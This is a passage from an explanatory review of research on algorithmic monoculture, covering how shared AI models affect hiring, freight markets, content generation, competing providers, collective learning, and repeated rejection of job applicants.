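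Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy reduced agreement by only about two percentage points. Raising the temperature helped more, but even at the highest setting the models matched more often than people did. Having each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better, reducing agreement between copies to 12%. The models still didn't choose evenly from their lists, so a deployer that wants a random choice should probably use a random number generator.

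Ballestero and colleagues also give a hiring example. Half the job seekers are highly productive, and each of two firms has posts for a quarter of all job seekers. Each firm's AI can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative but mislead about different people. If the firms study different documents, 73% of the people they hire are highly productive, compared with 69% if they study the same ones. Two firms that let the same model choose the document may both end up using CVs. If each firm tosses a coin instead, they study different documents half the time, and on average about 71% of their hires are highly productive. Since the documents are equally informative, choosing at random doesn't make either firm's own screening less accurate.

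### Prices and limited capacity

In the theorem, a candidate whom both firms want costs no more than anyone else. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which popular choices become more expensive. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to ship, chose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three trucking firms, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. Trucking firms that had to turn loads away raised their prices.

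When agents running on a GPT model saw all 20 carriers, one carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run. Given the same carriers, agents running on Claude and Gemini models had the same favourite. The crowding then eased. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Loads that it couldn't take went to other carriers, including new ones without ratings. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, demand still spread out, but it took longer. So limited capacity was the main reason demand spread out, and prices affected how quickly it did.

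With this correction, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and the shippers' surplus (what a delivery is worth to them minus its price) halved. Demand was still much more concentrated than with random choices.

Showing the agents how much room each carrier had left that day worked much better. The three most popular carriers' share of first choices at the end of the month fell from 46% to 29%, and the shippers' surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers rose from 0.63 to 0.76, because carriers took loads that would otherwise have gone unmatched. The difference between the combined and shippers' figures suggests that the carriers' surplus fell from about 0.44 to 0.35. Carriers may therefore resist disclosure even though it makes the market more efficient, and a platform that depends on their fees may side with them.

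Dividing the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clear effect, which is unsurprising since all three preferred the same carrier. With only five runs, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Showing each agent a random selection of ten carriers or fewer also kept demand spread out. These results are about crowding. They can't show whether shorter lists or shared mistakes lead shippers to worse carriers, because a carrier's reliability affected only its ratings and never the delivery itself.

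The fifty agents also had identical instructions apart from their stated priorities, so the crowding on the first day is probably a worst case.

In hiring, wages could have the same effect as freight prices. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that candidates a shared model ranks highly may be able to use their many offers to bargain for more pay. The higher pay would push some employers towards other candidates, but it wouldn't correct the ranking, so an employer could pay extra for someone the model had overrated.

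### Pooling every firm's judgement

In theory, the best remedy is to give every firm the same, much better ranking. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they all used an ensemble that averaged their separate rankings, however many firms there were.

The ensemble performs better than separate rankings because each hiring decision uses every firm's estimate instead of just one, even though the firms have the same total information in both cases. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 0.16, which raises the correlation between scores and true values from 0.89 to 0.99. Correlated errors would reduce this benefit, just as they reduce the benefit of separate rankings.

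Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such an ensemble is practical. One firm might give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media. A central vendor would have to repeat all this work, and each extra source might add too little to justify its cost. They expect competition to make up for some of this by rewarding firms that find useful information their rivals lack.

Competition also gives firms a reason to keep that information private, as the example with Ana, Ben and Cora shows. Suppose both firms use the shared model, which has accuracy 2.2, and also keep their own recruiters, who have accuracy 2 and make independent errors. Each firm can share its recruiters' ranking with its rival or keep it private. It combines all the rankings it can see to get the best expected order and hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The table gives the expected value of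 the firm's hire.

| | Rival shares its recruiters' ranking | Rival keeps it private |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares its own | 1.3095 | at most 1.2602 |
| Firm keeps its own private | 1.3531 | 1.2607 |

Full sharing gives each firm 1.3095, more than the 1.2415 it would expect if the model didn't exist. But each firm does better by keeping its ranking private, whatever its rival does, so neither shares. This is another prisoner's dilemma. A vendor could encourage sharing by giving the pooled ranking only to firms that contribute. The vendor would then have to check that contributions were genuine, because a firm could save money by submitting a careless ranking.

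Even without sharing, both firms do better than without the model (1.2607 against 1.2415). The harm in Theorem 1 disappears here because each firm combines the model with its own recruiters instead of choosing between them. The best way for a firm to combine them is to follow the model's ranking unless its recruiters put the model's first choice last, or its last choice first, while agreeing on the order of the other two candidates. In that case, the firm moves the disputed candidate one place from its position in the model's ranking.

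This is probably the most useful remedy for an employer because it needs no cooperation from anyone else. The employer does have to keep paying its recruiters. In the example, their judgement adds about 0.043 to the value of each hire compared with using the model alone, whether or not the rival keeps its recruiters. If Ana is worth $50,000 more than Ben, this is about $2,150 per hire. An employer that can save more than this per hire by dismissing its recruiters will do so, and its hires will get worse.

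The calculation also assumes that the recruiters rank the candidates before they see the model's ranking.

### Deliberate randomness

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that organisations should often allocate jobs, medical treatments and other scarce goods by weighted lottery. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason of fairness for someone to receive a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them would be unfair, and a lottery at least gives each a chance. Broome adds that a slightly weaker claim shouldn't leave a person with no chance. The lottery should therefore give everyone with a claim some chance, and a greater chance to those with stronger claims.

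Jain and colleagues give two more reasons for randomness. Predictions about people are uncertain, but an organisation that always picks the top scorers treats small differences in score as certain. A fixed rule can also make many organisations reject the same person, whereas separate lotteries would give that person several chances.

Employers can lose much of the model's benefit if they hire by lottery. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cora, the candidates whom the shared model ranks first, second and third are worth 1.48, 1 and 0.52 on average. If the firms fill their two posts by a lottery in which each candidate's chance of being drawn is proportional to this value, the candidate ranked last gets a job 43% of the time instead of never, and the one ranked first misses out 16% of the time. The expected value of each hire falls from 1.2388 to 1.0985. Purely random hiring would give 1, so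 the lottery loses almost 60% of the model's improvement over random hiring.

Weights that favoured the top candidates more strongly would lower the quality of hires by less and still meet Broome's conditions. But any lottery of this kind makes the employer's hires worse on average, so a self-interested employer has no reason to hold one. Jain and colleagues' examples of existing lotteries are admissions to public schools and medical schools and the allocation of COVID-19 treatments, where the organisation in charge is less likely to be competing for the best people.

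Hedden and Raghavan also question the moral argument. They point out that Broome gives no real argument for extending lotteries to people with unequal claims, and that fairness might simply require giving the job to the best-qualified person. A lottery also creates no new jobs, so it only changes who goes without one.

A developer can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, so each employer could pick one at random and gain some randomness without losing accuracy. But these models may not cover the full range of good decisions. If 25 people qualify for 10 places, there are over 3.2 million equally good ways to fill them. In a healthcare case study, *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the models produced an unrepresentative subset of the possible allocations, and many of the same people kept losing out.

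A self-interested employer could accept choosing among models at random because it loses little by doing so, but this helps only the people whom some models would accept and others would reject. All the models can make the same mistake about some people. If the records make a qualified patient look risky, every accurate model trained on those records may reject that patient. Organisations also usually take the people with the best scores, so someone whom every model ranks just below the cutoff never gets a place.

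### What model makers can do in training

A developer can also try to make its models fail on different people. As Cohen and colleagues showed, fresh training runs can't make up for gaps in the data, so the most direct approach is to train each model on separate data. If five models learn from five independent datasets of the original size, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular person, all five will misjudge that person only 0.001% of the time, but this takes five times as much data.

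If the developer can't get more data, it can divide what it has. Cohen and colleagues consider a dataset of 2n examples in a simplified setting where some rule of limited complexity, d, classifies everyone correctly. If the developer trains one model on each half, the chance that both misjudge a random person is at most of the order of

d/n

If it trains a single model on all the data and gives it to both firms, the corresponding chance can be as high as the order of

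(d/n) × log(n/d)

Splitting the data between two models can therefore reduce shared failures, even though each model sees only half of it. The guarantee covers only the chance that both models fail. Either model alone may be less accurate than one trained on all the data, which also matters to deployers.

A provider would therefore find it hard to sell the split versions. In the three-candidate example, two firms with independent models of accuracy 2 expect 1.2415 each, slightly more than the 1.2388 they get by sharing a model of accuracy 2.2. But if the more accurate model is also on sale, each firm will buy it, for the same reason that firms adopt the algorithm in Theorem 1. To prevent this, the provider would have to withhold its best model from both firms and explain to each why they would be better off with a less accurate one.

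Most deployers use models built on a base model that someone else trained. Cohen and colleagues show how sharing a base model can add to shared failures. Let q_B be the chance that a model built on base B misjudges a given person. If k firms build on the same base and their later training is independent, the chance that they all misjudge the person is the average of (q_B)ᵏ over the possible bases. If each firm has its own independent base, the chance is (the average of q_B)ᵏ. The chance with a shared base is never smaller than the chance with independent bases.

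Using different base models can make firms much less likely to all reject the same good applicant. Suppose one in ten possible base models has a blind spot that makes every model built on it reject a certain kind of good applicant, and the other nine don't. Five firms that share a base will all reject such an applicant 10% of the time, compared with 0.001% if they use five independent bases. Base models from different makers aren't fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

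Training another base model is expensive. The provider would bear the cost, while much of the benefit would go to its customers and to applicants who pay it nothing. Varying the later stages of training would be cheaper, and there is some reason to try it, since Bone and colleagues found that post-training made different companies' models choose more alike. But rerunning only the later stages generally can't remove a blind spot in the base model.

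## Content generation, competing model providers and learning over time

Firms that share a ranking still hire different people, because a candidate who accepts one job is no longer available to other employers. But two companies that ask the same AI model for an advertising slogan can both get the same one. Sharing a model also has different effects when customers can choose among several AI providers, or when people face the same choice repeatedly and learn from the results.

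### A game about producing content

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models producers who use AI to make content and earn less when others make the same thing. Its running example is Scattergories, a word game in which players get a letter and a category and score only if nobody else gives the same valid answer. For a fish beginning with S, "salmon" and "snapper" are both valid, but "snapper" is more likely to be unique.

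In the model, each player gets one output from an AI tool. An output of type k is worth dₖ to a player who is alone in producing it. If C players produce it, each of them gets

dₖ / C^γ

where γ (gamma) sets how much competition hurts. At γ = 1, the players split the value evenly. In Scattergories γ is infinite, so a repeated answer is worth nothing.

The model represents monoculture by assuming that players can use prompts and settings to make unusual outputs more likely, but can't make the tool produce an output more often than one it ranks higher. To check this assumption, Raghavan gave six small open language models 11 prompts at three temperatures each. Some of the prompts asked for answers that nobody else would think of. The rankings of answers changed much less between prompts than between models, and a standard clustering program sorted all the variants correctly by model.

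Suppose that two players share a tool, γ is 1, and there are two possible outputs, worth 3 and 2. A lone player would always produce the first. If both players do so, they get 1.5 each, and either could get 2 by switching. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each produces the first output with a probability p that makes the two outputs equally rewarding:

3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2)

The solution is p = 4/5, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1.8. If both lowered p to 3/5, each would expect 1.9, but either player could then gain by producing the more valuable output more often, partly at the other's expense.

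Raghavan proves that outputs become more varied as the number of players or the penalty for similarity rises. They are still generally less varied than would be best for the players as a group, although the price of anarchy is again at most 2.

Competition therefore discourages monoculture here, unlike in the hiring theorem. A content producer can deliberately avoid the tool's top-ranked answer, whereas an adopter in the theorem always takes the highest-ranked candidate left. How well this works depends on the tool's other answers. If a tool ranks three outputs worth 1, 0 and 1 in that order, a player can't produce the third without producing the worthless second at least as often. The last two outputs are therefore equivalent to two outputs worth 0.5 each.

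The result also requires similarity to be harmful. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. Two classes can get the same problems without harm, unless one teacher posts the solutions online.

### Why the best tool for one user can lose customers

A second tool could rank the output worth 2 first. A lone user would do worse with it, getting at most 2.5 by producing both outputs equally often, compared with 3 from the original tool. But if two players use different tools and each always produces its tool's top-ranked output, they get 3 and 2, for a total of 5, compared with 3.6 in the equilibrium where both use the original tool. Neither player wants to switch, so the worse tool keeps half the market because it ranks the outputs differently.

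Raghavan found a similar reversal when the six models played Scattergories on 25 combinations of letter and category. Players chose the temperature, and a seventh model checked the answers. For a lone player, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%. With enough competitors, Phi-3.5 earned more than Llama 3.1. When players could choose between the two models, a lone player chose Llama 3.1, but a clear majority of a larger group chose Phi-3.5.

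Llama 3.1's top answer was usually right, but much of the variety it produced at higher temperatures was wrong answers. Phi-3.5 produced a wider range of correct answers. Llama 3.1's more extensive post-training may have improved its top answer while making its other answers worse, though the experiment didn't test this. Both are small models from 2024, so these results are of little help in deciding which current model to buy.

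A model can keep some users even when it does worse than another model at every level of competition. Llama 3.2 earned less than Llama 3.1 at every level, but some players still chose it when the group was large enough. In another experiment, four image models generated app icons from written descriptions, and the customer chose the icon closest to a real one. CogView4 came closest on average, but other models kept part of the market because they sometimes came closer.

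A company that wants distinctive advertisements should compare a model's output with what its rivals are likely to produce, which most benchmarks don't do because they test each model alone. The company may also have to work at being different, since Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model often chose the same answer even when the prompt rewarded different ones. The equilibrium assumes that producers notice such overlap and adjust to it.

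### Providers that compete for users

Disagreement between AI providers can help users who can tell which provider is right for them. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, 2023) show that better data can remove this benefit. In their model, all providers have the same data and each tries to attract as many users as possible. Users choose a provider whose prediction is right for them, picking at random if there are several. The researchers measure welfare by the accuracy of the predictions users end up with, not by the value firms obtain.

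Suppose three providers each recommend one of two products, A or B. A suits 60% of users and B suits 40%, but the providers can't tell users apart. A single provider would recommend A to everyone and be wrong 40% of the time. With three providers, two recommend A and get 30% of users each, while the third recommends B and gets 40%. Every user can find a provider that recommends the right product, so nobody ends up with the wrong one.

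Better data then lets the providers distinguish two equal groups of users. B suits 60% of the first group, and A suits 80% of the second. A single provider would now be wrong only 30% of the time. The three providers still disagree about the first group. But in the second group, a provider recommending B would attract only 20% of users, less than the third it gets by recommending A like the others. All three therefore recommend A to the second group, and the users there whom B suits, a tenth of all users, get the wrong product.

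| Data | Error with one provider | Error with three, if users can tell who is right | Error with the same three, if users choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about individuals | 40% | 0% | 47% |
| Two distinguishable groups | 30% | 10% | 33% |

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the less common one suits a share α of the users in a group. With m equally popular providers, at least one offers the less common answer if α is above 1/m. If α is below 1/m, they all offer the more common answer, which is wrong for a share α of the group. Better data can therefore hurt users by pushing α below this threshold, although further improvement helps again as α shrinks towards zero. With two equally popular providers, the threshold is one half, so they always agree and better data never hurts.

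Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated competition between model providers using 50,000 photographs. Each provider trained a simple classifier on features from an existing image-recognition network. A lone provider made fewer errors with features from ResNet50 than from the older AlexNet. With three or four competing providers, users also got more accurate predictions when every provider used ResNet50. But with five or eight, users got more accurate predictions when every provider used AlexNet.

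In Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, firms become alike by adopting the same ready-made algorithm, and they lose because they compete for the same candidates. Competing model providers, by contrast, can become alike without adopting a rival's predictor, because better data makes the same answer the most profitable one for every provider. Users bear the loss, while the providers' market shares still add up to 100%.

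The harm also depends on users recognising the right prediction. If they chose at random, the same change in the data would help them, as the last column of the table shows. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that users could learn which prediction is right by trying several providers, which is plausible for film recommendations but much less so for a medical diagnosis.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies platforms that choose which models to offer their users. It finds that adding models to the market doesn't necessarily make users better off or the market more diverse, partly because the outcome depends on how strongly each model appeals to particular groups.

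### Learning from repeated choices

Suppose a website always recommends the restaurant with the highest average rating. If the best restaurant gets a few bad reviews in its first week, people may stop going, and its rating never has a chance to recover. Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option picked. The player must balance exploiting the option that looks best against exploring others that may be better.

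Hedden and Raghavan suggest that perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is a failure to explore. In their model, there are two options with different chances of success, and everybody starts with the same few trial results for each. People then arrive one at a time and take the option with the higher success rate so far. Under monoculture, each person sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people are split into k groups, and each person sees the initial trials and only their own group's later results.

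At the end, an observer who sees everyone's results picks the option with the higher observed success rate. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, given enough time, the observer is more likely to fail to pick the better option under monoculture.

The proof relies on each group eventually settling on one option for good. Let p be the probability, given the initial trials, that a group settles on the worse one. Under monoculture, the long-run chance of failure is p. Under polyculture, the observer fails in the long run only if all k groups settle on the worse option, which has probability pᵏ. If the groups settle on different options, the observer eventually has plenty of data on both.

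With p = 20% and five groups, the chance of failure falls from 20% to 0.03%. But all groups share the initial trials, so p depends on their results. If p were zero half the time and 40% otherwise, it would still average 20%, but all five groups would fail about 0.5% of the time. Separation doesn't help if the better option fails in a single initial trial and the worse one succeeds, because the worse option's success rate can then never fall to zero and no group ever tries the better one.

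The theorem is about what an observer can learn, not how well people do in the meantime. Each separate group is as likely to settle on the worse option as one large group would be. So in the long run, the average person gains nothing from polyculture until somebody pools the groups' results.

### A simulation with 100 candidates

Hiring forces some exploration because firms can't all hire the same person. Hedden and Raghavan tested whether this exploration is enough by simulating firms that hired from 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds. In each round, every firm hired the available candidate it expected to perform best. After the round, all the firms learned how everyone's hires had performed.

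The simulation started with five trial results for each candidate. All firms saw the same five under monoculture, while each firm had its own five under polyculture. Over 1,000 runs, polyculture led to better hires. It also made an observer with all the results better at identifying the best candidates. Both advantages held for every number of firms tested, whether the hiring order was fixed or random.

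Part of this advantage probably came from starting with more information. With ten firms, for example, polyculture begins with 50 trial results per candidate and monoculture with five. When the researchers gave all the firms the pooled results from polyculture, the firms made much better hires than under polyculture, and the observer identified the best candidates about equally well. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that keeping firms' information separate improves exploration in hiring.

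Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons to expect less trouble in practice. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some results with lower estimated quality to learn more about them. Enough exploration can also happen without any experiment if people's tastes differ, or if a minority of people ignore recommendations or like taking risks. An algorithm can also give a bonus to candidates whose quality is uncertain. Li, Raymond and Bergman, whom Hedden and Raghavan cite, applied an algorithm of this kind to a Fortune 500 company's hiring data. It selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates.

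These reasons apply more to a search engine than to a general AI model that many employers use to screen applicants. The model's maker may never learn how the hired applicants performed, and an employer has little reason to hire a doubtful candidate to improve its rivals' software.

### When a model's accuracy depends on who uses it

The hiring theorem treats the shared model's accuracy as fixed, but a model may learn from data that its users help produce. Employers find out how well applicants work only by hiring them. If every employer follows the same model and nobody hires the people it rejects, the data for later versions will not show that some of those rejections were mistakes. Firms with independent evaluators would have hired some of these people and recorded how well they worked.

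A model can also become less accurate because people stop finding things out for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) analyses this with Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. People can find an answer themselves at cost c or ask a model for free. If a right answer is worth 1, finding it themselves gives them 1 − c, and asking the model gives them q on average, where q is the model's accuracy. As long as q is higher than 1 − c, more people ask the model, so fewer produce the fresh information it learns from. Its accuracy falls until q = 1 − c, when users do no better than if the model didn't exist.

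This doesn't mean that everyone stops learning. Let u be the share of facts that change between versions of the model, and φ (phi) the share that people's own research supplies afresh. If the model copies everything else perfectly, its long-run accuracy is

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − u))

If finding out an answer costs a fifth of its value, accuracy settles at 80%. If a tenth of the facts change each round, people must supply about 29% of the facts each round to keep accuracy at that level. The result that nobody gains from the model assumes that finding out costs everyone the same. If costs differ, the people with the highest costs can still benefit.

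Le also trained successive versions of OPT-125m, a small language model from 2022. After ten generations of training only on earlier versions' output, 59% of the rare words remained in the training text. When 30% of each generation's text was new human writing, 81% remained. Keeping all the old text prevented such losses in a simpler model, but old text doesn't reflect facts that have changed since it was written. Developers can also buy human data or check their models' answers against outside sources, so widespread use doesn't have to make a model worse.

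If accuracy does fall, a shared model that began as an improvement can become harmful. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cora, two firms sharing a model of accuracy 2.3 each expect a hire worth 1.2497, more than the 1.2415 they would get with private evaluators. If the model's accuracy then falls to 2.18 because nearly everyone has adopted it, each firm expects only 1.2365. Neither gains by returning to its recruiters while the other keeps the model, because the model's accuracy is still above the adoption threshold of 2.137. One firm's return would also do little to restore the accuracy of a model with thousands of customers.

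The recruiters may be out of practice by then. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models workers whose skills change with their use of AI. Two populations with the same level of AI use and average skill can end up in opposite states, one relying on AI and the other working without it. The outcome depends on how skill is divided between users and non-users, so an employer may find it hard to reverse its decision even if it still employs enough capable recruiters.

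In the model in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who make an effort to learn gain knowledge about their own situation and add a little to everyone's general knowledge. Accurate personal advice from AI reduces that effort, so welfare can fall when the AI becomes more accurate. If people readily cut back their effort and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Better ways of pooling human knowledge always raise welfare in this model.

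How far people cut back is an empirical question. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical assessment of the theory, predicts little or no decline where licences, professional standards or reputation keep people learning. It identifies the predicted fall in the quality of AI advice as the theory's most vulnerable claim, because a more optimistic account, in which AI and human knowledge improve together, would not predict it. Baumann, Akçay and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, find that the effect on welfare depends on how much reason people have to do a task without AI and how badly models deteriorate when trained on their own output.

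A single AI model for everyone may make these feedback effects harder to manage. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models people who learn from one another and from an AI that trains on their beliefs. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of environments. Separate systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every modeled environment, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic or dimension.

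An experiment in cancer diagnosis gives some reason to think that AI help can improve people's own skills. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared participants who never had AI help with participants who had it for the first half of their cases. On later cases without AI, those who had received help were right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 77.8% for the others. Combining each group's individual judgements raised these figures to 93.2% and 82.1%.

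The AI-trained participants also lost less accuracy to shared mistakes. Their combined judgement was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors, compared with 5.3 points for the group without AI. The participants had AI help for only half of their cases, so the experiment can't show whether recruiters would keep their skills and independence after years of following a model's rankings.

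## Effects on applicants and evidence from hiring algorithms in use

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is only about applicants' value to employers, so it doesn't address the worry that one algorithm could keep some people from being hired anywhere.

In the example with Ana, Ben and Cora, the two firms always hire two of the three applicants. Sharing an algorithm of accuracy 2.2 changes only how often each applicant is the one left without a job.

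| Applicant without a job | Both firms use private evaluators | Both firms share the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Ben | 28.6% | 27.4% |
| Cora | 59.9% | 60.2% |

The firms lose because Ana misses out more often, but Ben gains. The two arrangements are equally good if all that matters is how many people have jobs.

The difference is much larger when the same people keep applying. Suppose the three compete every year for one-year jobs, each time at two new firms. If the firms use private evaluators that make fresh mistakes each year, Ana has about a 0.002% chance of going five years without a job. If every firm uses one algorithm whose ranking never changes, the same person misses out every year, and the chance that it is Ana is 12.4%.

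### The exclusion argument

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, call this kind of outcome systemic exclusion. In their view, an employer that turns someone down for a silly reason usually does that person no wrong, because employers have no duty to applicants to choose efficiently. But if most employers in a field turn someone down for the same reason, that person loses a large share of their opportunities in life. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an algorithm's mistake doesn't provide. Even a rule that helps employers choose well might not justify such a large loss.

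Human recruiters also reject applicants for silly or prejudiced reasons, but those reasons vary from one recruiter to another. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so applicants could find fairer employers elsewhere. Two prejudiced recruiters may also choose different people from the group they undervalue, whereas they will choose the same people if both follow one algorithm.

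Hedden and Raghavan recount the real case of Kyle Behm, taken from a book by Cathy O'Neil. Employers kept rejecting Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. According to the abstract of a talk by Creel (MIT LIDS, *AI4Society Seminar*, 2025), different models trained on the same data could also repeatedly reject the same person. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, add that algorithms are good at exploiting existing social patterns, so the people they exclude may often be those already worse off.

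In later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that people whom a shared system excludes could reasonably reject it if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion without simply shifting it to other people. This is probably the strongest form of the argument, because it doesn't require the algorithm to be biased or even unusually inaccurate.

### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that the alternatives only change who is excluded. If firms have 90 jobs for 100 applicants, ten will go without a job however the firms choose. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, even when the firms share a ranking. Once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next firm.

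Creel is mainly concerned with software that decides which applications a recruiter will read. A shared filter reduces the number of people considered by at least one recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can give someone practice or confidence, but they doubt that being considered is worth much to a person who doesn't get the job. They compare the filter to a sports league's regular season. A team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began.

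They also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that a whole social group will go without jobs. If every algorithm ranked all the members of some group or other last, sharing one would certainly exclude a group, while using separate algorithms might not. But if no algorithm were that biased, sharing one could never exclude a whole group, while using separate algorithms still could, through an unlucky combination of choices. A single ranking might also make discrimination easier to detect.

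Hedden and Raghavan separately address the objection about Ana's five years without work, which the fixed number of jobs doesn't answer. They argue that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings change. Separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so A and C get jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B still has no job. When the firms share a ranking, a change in who is ranked last always changes who misses out.

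Hedden and Raghavan conclude only that it is far from clear which system spreads jobs more evenly over time. That seems right in general, but the exclusion argument still has some force wherever a shared tool is slow to change its assessment of a person.

### Empty posts and fixed pass marks

The fixed-jobs reply assumes that firms fill the same number of posts whether or not they share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan note that congestion could prevent this. It does so in the three-candidate example if both firms make one offer at the same moment and have no time for a second. With a shared algorithm, they both choose the same person, so one post always stays empty. With private evaluators, they choose the same person 42.9% of the time and fill 1.57 posts on average. The combined value of their hires is 1.48 with the shared algorithm and 2.12 with private evaluators, so sharing reduces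 the value by 30%, compared with 0.2% in the original example.

Two firms that understood this would not both adopt the algorithm. If an applicant with two offers picks one at random, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm expects 0.74 if it adopts too and 1.05 if it uses its own evaluator. Jobs are therefore most likely to stay unfilled where employers don't know which tools their rivals use, or where the best candidates are gone before an employer can make a second offer.

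A fixed pass mark can have a similar effect. Suppose five employers have jobs for half of all applicants. The applicants are equally good, so their scores differ only by luck, and everyone applies to all five. If the scores are independent, each employer needs to accept only about 13% of applicants, because everybody gets five chances:

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ ≈ 0.5

If the employers share one score, each has to accept the top 50% of applicants. Peng and Garg prove that in their model, the cutoff that fills every post is always lower when firms share a score. If the five employers switched to a shared score but still accepted only the top 13%, they would leave almost three quarters of their posts empty.

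Hedden and Raghavan object that this compares two markets with different numbers of jobs, and that there is no evidence that polyculture leads to much lower unemployment. Employers with empty posts would presumably lower the pass mark. The objection is convincing for a warehouse that needs 50 packers by Monday, but less so for an employer that would rather leave a post empty than hire below its usual standard.

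The reply may also be weaker for loans. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because, they argue, lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. But a bank that can raise more money whenever it finds more good borrowers doesn't have a fixed number of loans. If such banks all used one score and one cutoff, fewer people might get credit. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing a ranking excludes more people where nothing limits how many prizes one person can win. Their example is film awards, since every awards show could choose the same actor.

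### First choices and extra applications

Applicants who get a job may be happier with it under monoculture. In Peng and Garg's model, where applicants' preferences among the firms are random, everyone hired under monoculture gets their favourite firm. In the example with five employers, half of the applicants find work under either system. This means that 50% of all applicants get their first choice with the shared score, compared with 13% with independent scores.

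The comparison is harder when applicants differ in ability. With many firms and light-tailed errors, a strong applicant is almost certain to find a job under polyculture, but one unlucky score can keep them out of work under monoculture. Monoculture makes some of these applicants more likely to get their first choice but also more likely to get no job, so their preference depends on how much risk they can bear.

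Peng and Garg assume equally accurate scores when they compare applicants' chances of getting their first choice. To test the assumption of random preferences, they simulated 1,000 applicants and ten firms with 50 jobs each, and varied how much applicants' tastes overlapped. In every case, applicants still got jobs they liked better under monoculture. But the advantage must disappear if everyone has identical tastes, because only 50 people can work at the favourite firm.

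A shared score also removes the benefit of extra applications. In the example, an applicant who applies to one employer has a 50% chance of a job with the shared score, and applying to the other four doesn't change that. With independent scores, one application gives a 13% chance and five give 50%. Peng and Garg prove that this difference holds generally in their model.

When employers share a score, applying to more of them helps less. This could make hiring fairer, because people with more money and time can usually apply more widely. Peng and Garg cite figures from US college admissions, where students who submitted at least 15 applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. But someone whose shared score is too low can't make up for it by searching harder for a sympathetic employer.

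### A study of 156 employers

The main evidence from actual hiring comes from the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, in industries from finance to warehousing.

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. On average it recommends 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

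The researchers treat applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, since an average position attracted 2,404 applications and employers could hardly review them all. The fixed-jobs reply doesn't cover this kind of pass mark, because any number of applicants can pass. But an average position would have had about 1,400 recommended applicants, most of whom presumably didn't get the job.

Bommasani and colleagues measured how often people were rejected everywhere they applied. As in the 2022 experiments, they compared this rate with the rate expected if the decisions were independent. For example, if three positions have rejection rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, independent decisions would result in 6% of the people who applied to all three being rejected from all of them (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5).

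Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and decisions were independent, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The study's baseline is more precise because it uses each position's actual rejection rate. The observed rate was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications.

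The figure for ten applications comes from only 522 people and represents about 21 of them. About 84% of the people in the data applied only once, so their records provide no evidence about repeated rejection.

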